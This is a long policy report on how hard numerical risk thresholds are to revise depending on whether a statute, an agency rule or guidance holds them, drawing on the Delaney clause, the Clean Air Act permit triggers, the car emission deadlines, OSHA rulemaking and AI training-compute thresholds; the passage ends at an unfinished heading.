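# Numerical risk thresholds in statute, regulation and guidance: how hard each is to revise

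## Numerical risk thresholds and the three kinds of legal text that hold them

A numerical risk threshold is a number in a legal text that fixes when a duty, a ban or a presumption about a risk applies. The number may measure a dose of radiation, the lead in a toy, the tons of a pollutant a factory emits or, since 2023, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Legislatures write some of these numbers into statutes, and agencies set others in binding rules or in guidance that does not formally bind the people it addresses. A number that made sense when adopted can become a bad one as science, prices or technology change, and the kind of text it is in determines who may change it and by what procedure. Whether an easier procedure leads to more or faster changes is a separate, factual question.

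Any such number is somewhat arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, give the example of a speed limit, where nobody can say why 65 miles per hour is acceptable and 66 is not. The working group, which advised California's governor on AI, concedes in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that most risks rise smoothly while a threshold is a single cutoff, and that a threshold has to use what people can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk. But a number lets lawmakers set a line that companies can find in advance.

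### Limits, triggers and presumptions

Some thresholds are limits that nobody may exceed. The US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act caps lead at 100 parts per million in any part of a children's product that a child can reach. A toy that exceeds the cap is illegal even if its maker was careful.

Other thresholds are triggers, which are lawful to cross but impose duties on those who do. American workplace safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain logs of injuries and illnesses, so hiring an eleventh person can mean having to keep them. Under one Clean Air Act program, a chemical plant that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. This definition fits triggers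 well but doesn't cover the other two jobs that thresholds do.

A threshold can also set up a presumption, which the law takes as true until somebody proves otherwise. California's Vehicle Code presumes that a driver with 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood was under the influence, but the driver may bring evidence against this. A separate provision of the code uses the same figure as a limit, banning driving at 0.08 percent outright. The European Union's AI Act also contains a presumption, that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

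How much harm a badly chosen number does depends on whether it serves as a limit, a trigger or a presumption. A misplaced limit bans something harmless or permits something dangerous, whatever the facts of the case. A misplaced trigger wastes effort on paperwork or lets a risky activity go unexamined. A misplaced presumption does less harm because evidence can correct it case by case, although somebody has to pay for gathering that evidence.

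### Statute, agency rule and guidance

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. For an American federal statute, the House of Representatives and the Senate must approve the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. A statute binds everyone it covers and the agencies that enforce it. To change a number in a statute, the legislature has to pass another statute. Courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution, but they cannot strike one down for being poorly reasoned.

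An executive body such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues agency rules, also called regulations, under power that a statute gives it. A rule is law if it stays within that power. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 1987 appeals court decision holding that a valid rule binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute".

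An agency can amend or revoke its own rule, generally through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them before issuing the final text. Congress can override the rule by statute or deny the agency money to enforce it. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a faster route, a resolution of disapproval passed by both houses. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void, and according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency may not reissue it in the same form without Congress's approval. Courts can also strike down a rule.

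Guidance is a published statement of how an authority reads the law or plans to apply it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) distinguishes interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads a law, from policy statements, which describe how it plans to use its discretion. An agency can issue or withdraw either kind without notice and comment, so a change takes less time and fewer staff. Lawyers broadly agree that policy statements bind nobody, but they agree less about whether interpretive rules do. Congress can also overturn guidance under the Congressional Review Act, since the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the Act's scope, reads it as covering documents without the force of law.

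A company is legally free to ignore a number in guidance, but in practice it may not dare to. Critics complain that agencies treat their own guidance as binding. Others think companies feel pressure even when the agency acts in good faith, because they would rather match the published figure than argue with the official who will judge them. Defenders of guidance reply that agencies do not generally use it to escape scrutiny, and some empirical research supports them.

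The three kinds of text often overlap. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that many American regimes define a term generally in the statute and in more detail in an agency rule. The agency can then change its own figure but cannot override the statute's.

In the European Union, the counterparts of a statute are the regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and the directive, which member states must write into their own law. An EU "regulation" is therefore what an American would call a statute. The nearest thing to an agency rule is the delegated act, which the European Commission can use to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's guidelines correspond to agency guidance.

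### Four ways to measure how hard a number is to revise

"Hard to revise" can mean that many bodies must agree to a change, that a change takes a long time, that few changes have ever happened, or that a court is likely to strike down the new number. A threshold that is hard to revise in one of these senses is often easier to revise in another, so each needs its own measure.

The number of bodies that must act on a revision is the easiest measure to find, because the legal procedure shows it before the revision begins. An ordinary American statute needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president. A rule needs approval from the agency and, if the rule is significant, a review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House. Guidance usually needs approval only from the agency.

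Revision time is the time from when an authority or its advisers call for a new number to the day that number applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that notice and comment takes several months to several years, and that White House review typically adds several months for the rules that need it. Those figures leave out the time before the agency starts that process, which can make a large difference. If an agency's scientists recommend a lower limit and its leadership proposes nothing for ten years, those ten years count as revision time, even though no other body prevented the change.

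The number of times a threshold has been revised needs careful interpretation. A threshold that has stood for forty years may be too hard to revise, or it may have been right all along. Frequent revisions are not clearly good either, since an agency that must keep correcting a number may have picked the wrong thing to measure.

How vulnerable a threshold is to a court challenge depends heavily on the kind of text that holds it. A court can vacate an agency rule on any of four grounds listed by the Congressional Research Service: the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. Of these, only the constitutional ground is much use against an act of Congress.

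In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule interpreting "small electric motors", a term in a federal energy law, to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that nothing above 1 horsepower was small. The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that the same rule would probably be harder to defend today, and that agencies may regulate more cautiously to avoid being sued. An agency is much safer if its statute explicitly tells it to define the term.

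A court may decline to review guidance, because courts review only "final" agency action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) explains that final action must settle rights or duties or carry legal consequences. One appeals court refused to review EPA guidance on mining permits because the states that issued the permits could disregard it. The same court did review EPA guidance on air pollution monitoring, despite a standard disclaimer that it was not binding, because it required state authorities to fix gaps in existing rules. An agency that relies heavily on a number in guidance therefore risks having a court treat the guidance as a rule that should have gone through notice and comment.

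Counting the bodies that must agree to a revision shows who can block it, but not whether anyone will start one. A single agency with full power over a number can leave it alone for as long as it likes, so fewer bodies do not necessarily mean faster or more frequent revision. A duty to review the number seems to help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies procedure. The study found that agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for doing so ("at least every X years"). That finding concerns only reviews, and an agency can review a number without changing it.

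The time it takes to make or change a rule also varies. Congress can give an agency a deadline or excuse it from notice and comment. Agencies can skip steps when they have good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The threat of a lawsuit slows an agency that wants to build a solid record, but a court can also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably.

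The Institute for Law & AI describes the choice between statute and rule as a trade-off. Passing a statute takes more political effort, and a bill can fail at more points, but a statute has "a greater degree of democratic legitimacy and legal resiliency" than a rule. Elected representatives voted for the number, and many of the arguments that can defeat a rule are unavailable against a statute. A rule gives up some of that protection for expertise and speed. This seems right as a description of legal structure, but predicting that agencies will update their numbers sooner requires evidence from particular numbers, because an agency's legal power to act quickly is weak evidence that it will.

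### How a number goes wrong with age

As a threshold ages, it may start to cover things that are harmless or miss things that are dangerous. Lawyers call these problems overinclusion and underinclusion.

American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in the first way. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls were ineffective at best. The number was flexible, judging by how often it was revised, but changing it could not fix a measure that no longer identified the right machines. This is why *The California Report on Frontier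 AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers provide for changing the metric as well as the value.

Underinclusion is harder to notice than overinclusion, because companies that an outdated threshold misses have no burden to complain about. Arnold and Bernardo add that a threshold can fail in both directions at once, burdening systems that have proved safe while missing newer, riskier ones that fall below it. They expect compute thresholds in AI law to go out of date by default.

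### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would correspond to FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, which measures hardware performance. The best-known thresholds in AI law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach the lower one, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days. Regulators like the measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and because, as Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks.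 There is less agreement about what to count. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, while the EU AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP soon becomes both too broad and too narrow. Training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a threshold that once covered a handful of models comes to cover many more, some of them no longer remarkable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of training compute every nine months, so a capable model can fall below the same threshold.

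Developers can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates the effect with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could reason at length or try many times. None of the existing regimes it surveys imposes a duty based on the computing power a model uses once it is running.

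## Numbers written into statutes

A member of Congress who wants to change a number in a federal statute has to introduce a bill, which goes through the same stages as any other. Bills usually go to a committee first, and most get no further because the committee never takes them up. In the Senate, opponents can generally prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress, and its supporters have to start again.

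None of these stages has a minimum length, though. Congress does not have to go through notice and comment, so when its leaders agree, it can change a statute in days, faster than an agency can usually change a rule. A statutory number is hard to revise because someone must persuade several hundred politicians to spend time on it rather than on issues their voters know about.

The agency that administers the statute can ask Congress for a new number but cannot adopt one itself, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), a dispute over greenhouse gas permits, the Supreme Court accepted that agencies must settle questions Congress left open. But the Court wrote that an agency without the resources to carry out a clear command "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law".

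Agencies have therefore looked for exceptions in the existing text. Courts recognise a *de minimis* doctrine, under which the law does not concern itself with trifles, and they sometimes depart from a statute's literal words to avoid absurd results. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a federal appeals court held that agencies can usually exempt trivial cases unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The Clean Air Act required a permit for any change to a large plant that increased its emissions, without stating by how much, and the court let EPA ignore small increases. An agency has less room to interpret a figure than a word such as "increases", because 100 cannot plausibly be read as 100,000.

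Congress can avoid the problem by letting an agency amend the number. Other legislatures face the same choice, for example with the European Union's air pollution limits and California's compute threshold for AI.

### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe before using them. The law's Delaney clause barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress wrote an almost identical clause for colour additives in 1960. Both clauses in effect set a limit of zero, though neither contains a numeral. Once the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer in test animals, it has to refuse approval, however little of the additive people would eat.

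Zero was a defensible limit at the time. Arthur Flemming, the secretary whose department included the FDA, told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and he promised to ask for the power to set tolerances if science ever made that possible. Some scientists wanted the department to be free to allow minute amounts, but a House committee turned them down, reasoning that Congress would look at the evidence again if the science changed.

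In 1962, Congress made an exception for carcinogenic livestock drugs such as diethylstilbestrol, provided they did not harm the animals and left no detectable residue in the meat, according to a court opinion on Louisiana State University's Medical and Public Health Law Site. The limit stayed at zero for other additives while toxicologists kept finding carcinogens. A cosmetics trade association later told a court that scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958 but 37 by 1978, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The association's list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D.

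The FDA began to look for a way around the clause. It approved the dye Green No. 5, which contained traces of an impurity that caused cancer in test animals, although the dye as a whole did not. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). In June 1985 the FDA went further and began accepting additives that were themselves carcinogenic if the risk was minimal. Soon afterwards, the Cato Institute article *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* described this as effectively overturning more than 25 years of interpretation.

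Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued after the FDA applied the new policy to approve the dyes Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for externally applied cosmetics in August 1986. The FDA agreed that both dyes caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The FDA considered any lifetime risk below 1 in a million trivial and claimed "inherent authority" to disregard it.

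In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, nine times the risk from Red No. 19. The court also recognised that the clause could make people less safe, because a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the law allowed.

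Yet the judges ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". In the provision next to the clause, Congress had given the FDA discretion over every hazard except cancer. The House committee had also considered and rejected a very similar exception in 1960. The FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye could cause tumours in rats without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The judges thought this was the same exception in another form. They concluded that Congress had meant the FDA to come back to it for relief if the rule worked badly. They said that moment "may well have arrived", but that the court could not "provide the desired escape".

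The cosmetics association had warned that an absolute clause might eventually force the FDA to ban essential nutrients. The D.C. Circuit replied that the FDA would then alert Congress and Congress would respond. Events involving pesticides tested that prediction over the following decade.

Pesticide residues had come under the Delaney clause through processed food. A separate section of the food law covered residues on raw crops and let EPA weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. As the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) explains, a residue permitted on a crop could "flow through" into processed food unless processing concentrated it above the raw-crop limit. Above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and was illegal if it was carcinogenic. A pesticide could therefore be lawful on a tomato but not in tomato paste. The council's committee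 recommended a single standard for raw and processed food, based on negligible risk.

In 1988 EPA adopted a negligible-risk policy without new legislation. The Government Accountability Office reported that EPA generally treated an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or less as negligible. EPA kept its approvals of four pesticides for processed food (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) even though it had found them to be carcinogens. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Delaney clause did not allow this.

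Growers stood to lose more than the use of four chemicals in processed food, because EPA's "coordination policy" called for cancelling the raw-crop approval of any pesticide that could not get approval for processed food. Farmers would then be unable to use the pesticide at all. EPA was slow to follow up, and GAO found that it had proposed revoking the processed-food approvals at issue in the case but had not yet revoked the matching raw-crop ones. Still, farmers and pesticide makers now had a strong reason to want a new statute.

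President Clinton signed the Food Quality Protection Act in August 1996, after the House passed it by 417 votes to 0. The Act took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and put raw and processed food under one safety standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The National Research Council had recommended a single standard nine years earlier. The Act also required EPA to ensure that residue limits protected infants and children, so members of Congress could vote for it without appearing to weaken a cancer law. *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997) criticised the Act's "dangerous compromises".

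The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the Delaney clause still applied to food additives other than pesticide residues, contrary to many reports that Congress had repealed it. Congress also left the colour-additive clause unchanged.

Red No. 3 is a dye that gives sweets and cake icing a cherry-red colour. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics and external drugs because it caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but left the dye's separate approval for food in place. In November 2022, according to the Federal Register's *Filing of Color Additive Petition* (2023), the Center for Science in the Public Interest and others petitioned the FDA to revoke that approval. The FDA agreed in January 2025. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of swallowed medicines until January 2028.

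The FDA (2025) said it revoked the approval "as a matter of law", not because of any danger to people. The tumours came from a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and people typically consume far less of the dye than the rats did. Studies in humans and other animals had not shown the same effect. The FDA added that claims that the dye in food puts people at risk "are not supported by the available scientific information".

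The FDA banned an ingredient without evidence that it harmed anyone, because a statute required it to. The agency had known about the rat tumours for 35 years, and the clause would have required the same decision in 1990, but the FDA did not enforce the fixed threshold until someone outside the agency filed a petition.

Food companies may still challenge the order. Shaheen, in the University of Toledo's law review, suggests that they could use *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies, to reopen the question of trivial risk. That argument looks hard to win, because in 1987 the D.C. Circuit read the clause for itself, without deferring to the FDA, and thought Congress's intent was clear.

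### Greenhouse gases and the 100-ton permit

The Delaney clause became outdated as scientists learned more about cancer. The Clean Air Act's permit triggers failed because they came to cover a pollutant that Congress had not considered when it set them.

Since 1977, a company that builds or substantially alters a large plant in an area with clean air has needed a construction permit. To get one, it must use the best available technology to control its emissions. A plant counts as large if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons if it is in one of 28 listed industries. In 1990 Congress added a separate operating permit for plants that could emit 100 tons a year. This permit collects all of a plant's air pollution duties in one document.

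Congress had chosen the 1977 figures carefully, using an EPA memorandum that listed the emissions of a typical plant in each industry. The smallest category of boilers emitted about 2 tons a year and the next about 53, so a 100-ton trigger would exclude most of these boilers. Senator James McClure said that the law should not reach "a heating plant at a community college". But the memorandum covered conventional pollutants, such as soot and sulphur dioxide, and burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than it does of these. A gas boiler near the bottom of the memorandum's smallest category could emit 250 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

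This did not matter until EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that they fell within the Act's general definition of an air pollutant, and EPA then set greenhouse gas standards for cars, to take effect on January 2, 2011. EPA read the Act to mean that regulating a pollutant from cars also brought it into the permit programs for factories and buildings. In *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010), EPA estimated the effects of applying the statutory numbers to greenhouse gases.

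| | Before greenhouse gases | With greenhouse gases, at 100 and 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | at most 800 | almost 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of construction permits to the authorities | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Plants and buildings needing operating permits | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of operating permits to the authorities | $62 million | $21 billion |

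Most of the facilities newly required to get permits would have been shops, offices and apartment buildings. EPA estimated that a construction permit would cost each of them almost $60,000 on average, and that applicants would wait ten years or more. Every state and local permitting authority that commented on the point said it could not run the programs at the statutory thresholds.

EPA replaced those numbers with its own in the Tailoring Rule. From January 2011, a plant that needed a construction permit because of another pollutant also had to control greenhouse gases if its project added at least 75,000 tons a year. From July 2011, a plant that could emit at least 100,000 tons a year needed permits because of its greenhouse gases alone, and so did an expansion of such a plant that added at least 75,000 tons. EPA counted these tons in carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by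 how much it warms the climate. It planned to consider lower thresholds later, but none below 50,000 tons before April 2016.

The Tailoring Rule was a large improvement as policy. EPA calculated that requiring operating permits at the statutory trigger would cover 78 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, with about 6 million permit holders and a cost to the permitting authorities of $21 billion a year. Under the rule, permits would cover 67 percent of those emissions, with 15,550 permit holders and a cost of $69 million a year. EPA argued that Congress could not have intended the absurd results of applying the statutory numbers literally, that an agency may depart from commands that are impossible to administer, and that it could carry out a statute one step at a time.

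Five justices of the Supreme Court rejected this in June 2014. They held that EPA had created the difficulty itself by reading "any air pollutant" in the permit provisions to include greenhouse gases. EPA had given those words a narrower meaning for decades and could have done so again. The Court found it "hard to imagine a statutory term less ambiguous than the precise numerical thresholds", and held that an agency may not change a number in a statute to make its own unworkable reading of another phrase tolerable.

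EPA also could not defend the rule as a decision about whom to prosecute. The Act lets private citizens sue polluters, who can face penalties of up to $37,500 a day. Small buildings would have been open to such suits even if EPA had promised not to act against them, so the rule had to declare their emissions lawful, which only Congress could do.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by three colleagues, thought the majority had put the exception in the wrong place. He argued that if judges can read "any air pollutant" to exclude greenhouse gases, they can also read "any source" to exclude small sources that Congress never meant to burden. His reading would have kept the largest emitters in the programs, which seems closer to what Congress wanted from a law about large plants. But the majority objected to letting EPA decide from year to year which sources were small, as his reading would have allowed.

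EPA lost little in practice. By seven votes to two, the Court let it require greenhouse gas controls at plants that needed construction permits anyway. The government's lawyer told the justices that those plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and that the 100,000-ton trigger and any later steps would have added only 3 percent. The Court also left the 75,000-ton figure in place, but warned that EPA would have to justify it as the level below which emissions were trivial. That figure did not contradict the statute, because Congress had put no number in the requirement to use the best technology. In August 2015 EPA removed the parts of the Tailoring Rule that the courts had struck down.

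Congress never changed the 100- and 250-ton thresholds. In 2009 the House passed a climate bill that would have kept greenhouse gases from triggering these permit requirements, but the Senate never voted on it. After EPA issued the Tailoring Rule, small businesses had much less to fear, so Congress had less reason to revisit the thresholds.

The greenhouse gas requirements that remain are now in doubt for another reason. In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and repealed the car standards based on it, effective April 20, 2026. In *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding is Final* (2026), a briefing for companies that need permits, Trinity Consultants advised that construction permits still covered greenhouse gases above 75,000 tons at plants needing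 a permit for another pollutant. The firm warned that this coverage might end if the withdrawal survived in court, unless the separate standards for power plants gave EPA another basis for it.

EPA has since weakened that other basis. *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency repealed part of the power plant standards in September and had a separate proposal to rescind the rest. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that a coalition including Massachusetts and California is contesting the withdrawal of the 2009 finding, and that the case was still pending on November 19. The 100- and 250-ton triggers still apply to conventional pollutants, whatever the court decides.

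### The car standards that Congress postponed

Congress changed the numbers in another part of the Clean Air Act twice within seven years. The 1970 Act required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent from 1970 levels, starting with the 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels, starting with the 1976 models. Manufacturers had no proven way to do this in mass production, and Congress intended the deadlines to make them find one. EPA could postpone each deadline by one year, which it did in 1973, but any longer delay needed a statute.

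The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and car makers argued that emission controls wasted fuel. In June 1974 Congress postponed the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon standards to the 1977 models and the nitrogen oxide standard to the 1978 models. It also let EPA grant one more year on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. EPA did so in 1975, so all three standards were then due to take effect with the 1978 models.

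A bill to postpone them again died in October 1976, when senators from Utah, who objected to its provisions on clean-air areas, talked until the session ended. By the following summer manufacturers were about to start building cars they could not legally sell, and warned of plant closures. In August 1977 Congress put off the hydrocarbon standard to 1980 and the full carbon monoxide standard to 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxides limit itself, from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0, starting in 1981.

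Both revisions had to go through the same procedure as any amendment of the Delaney clause, but the car makers had two advantages that the users of Orange No. 17 lacked. First, if Congress did not act by a fixed date, a large industry would have to stop selling its product, and every member could see who would be blamed. Second, they were organised. A handful of companies made nearly all American cars and employed people in many districts, and the car workers' union also supported a delay. By contrast, a cosmetics company that lost a dye could usually switch to another, and its customers would hardly notice.

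The history of the Delaney clause counts against cancer as the main explanation for the difference. A vote to allow carcinogens in food is much harder to defend than a vote to postpone a deadline, since a politician who postpones a deadline can still claim to support the goal. But Congress has been willing to tolerate a carcinogen when enough people stood to lose something they valued. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Dieters, diabetics and soft drink companies protested, and by November Congress had suspended the ban. Livestock producers got their exemption within four years of the original clause, and pesticide users got theirs four years after *Les v. Reilly*.

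The greenhouse gas permits also came with a near deadline and worried industries, but Congress passed nothing, most likely because EPA's rule removed the emergency before the deadline arrived. For pesticides, *Les v. Reilly* instead ended the informal exception that had let Congress ignore the problem. An agency that works around a bad number may spare people real harm and thereby help keep the number in the statute.

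The car makers succeeded even though at least some of the original standards could be met. Honda had already built an engine that met the 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and most American manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 even under the weaker interim standards. The people who would have breathed cleaner air had no comparable deadline they could use to press Congress. Congress did not restore the limit of 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides a mile until 1990, starting with the 1994 model year.

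## Numbers in agency rules: limits on workplace and outdoor air

An agency can change the numbers in its own rules through notice and comment, without waiting for Congress, but the results have been very different for workplace and outdoor air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) still enforces hundreds of workplace limits that date from the 1960s, while EPA has lowered its annual limit on fine particles in outdoor air twice since setting the first in 1997.

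### The steps and how long they take

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, or nearly eight years. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, a rule on scaffolds at construction sites, took 19 years.

On average, OSHA took about 54 months to publish a proposal, more than half the total time it needed to finish a rule. In that time its staff work out how dangerous the hazard is, whether it is technically possible for employers to control it, and whether they can afford to. Courts require OSHA to answer the last two questions separately for each industry. Much of the information has to be collected inside factories, which OSHA's researchers can generally visit only with the employer's permission. A survey of an industry takes at least a year to design and clear with the White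 House budget office. If a rule would significantly burden small businesses, OSHA, like only two other federal agencies, must also convene a panel of them, which adds about eight months.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews the draft, and reviews the rule again before OSHA makes it final. Between the two reviews, OSHA takes written comments and holds a public hearing, where a judge presides and opponents may cross-examine witnesses. Most agencies need only take written comments. OSHA took an average of 39 months to go from proposal to final rule.

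Many rules stall without anyone formally rejecting them. The officials who run OSHA typically stay about three years, less than half the length of an average rulemaking, and they tend to bring new priorities. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* reports that Revae Moran, who led the GAO study, could find no record of why the scaffold rule took 19 years. Rushing one rule can also delay others. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, to a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, and finished the rule a year after proposing it. Congress then voided it with a resolution of disapproval.

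The 93-month average probably understates the wait for a new limit. GAO started counting when OSHA announced work on a standard, which may be years after scientists called for one. It also left out unfinished standards, such as the one for silica dust, which OSHA began working on in 1997 and issued in 2016. But OSHA is slower than most agencies. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported GAO's finding that OSHA's rules take about 50 percent longer than EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's.

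### Defending a new number in court

Anyone harmed by a rule can generally sue. Under the usual test, a court strikes down a rule if the agency relied on something Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgment. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the Reagan administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule just as it must justify issuing one.

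In 2009 the Court added that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. If the new policy relies on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, the agency must also explain why it no longer accepts those findings.

These duties make it easier to keep an existing number than to change it. An agency that changes a limit needs a record that will survive a lawsuit, but an agency that does nothing usually doesn't have to explain why. OSHA needs an especially thorough record because its statute requires courts to decide whether "substantial evidence" supports a standard. GAO's experts considered this test stricter than the usual one and thought it lengthened OSHA's research.

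*Loper Bright* (2024) overturned a 1984 precedent, and judges now decide for themselves which reading of an unclear statute is best. A number is therefore at risk if the agency derived it from a vague word, as with the "small" motors.

A number that Congress told the agency to choose is still well protected in court. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a case about the fine-particle limit, the D.C. Circuit applied *Loper Bright* to the question of what the Clean Air Act lets EPA do. But the Act leaves the level of an air standard to "the judgment of the Administrator", and the court respected that choice and gave EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on the scientific data.

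*Loper Bright* may also favour old definitions over new ones. The Supreme Court said in that case that earlier decisions upholding agency actions remain good law, even where the courts had deferred to the agency. An agency can therefore rely on such a decision if it keeps its definition, but has to defend a revised definition afresh. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* identifies the major questions doctrine as another obstacle to quick updating, because courts applying it expect clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a matter of vast economic or political importance.

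### Attempts to skip public comment

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", when comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A new administration cannot easily use this exception to remove its predecessor's numbers. Repeals also need notice and comment, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* notes, and courts read the exception narrowly. According to Just Security, courts treat comments as "unnecessary" only for routine rules that matter little to industry or the public.

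In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules that they considered unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to use the good-cause exception where they could. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* reports that the Energy Department also skipped public comment when it repealed a showerhead rule on the president's order. The department cannot change the limit of 2.5 gallons a minute, which is set by statute. But its definition of a showerhead determined whether the limit applied to a whole fitting or to each nozzle, so changing the definition could multiply the water a shower may use.

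*Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) counted 182 final rules that skipped notice and comment, out of roughly 600 that six science agencies issued in the administration's first six months. Minovi works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's deregulation. The count does not prove that agencies skip comment more often than before, since GAO found in 2012 that agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010. It is more unusual to use the exception to notice and comment for a contested repeal because the president ordered it.

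Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe these repeals as part of a wider strategy involving all three branches of government. In one version, an agency stops defending an earlier administration's rule and asks a court to strike it down. If the court agrees, the rule ends without a proposal or public comment.

The administration has also made new limits harder to issue. A January 2025 executive order directed agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one.

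### Workplace limits from the 1960s

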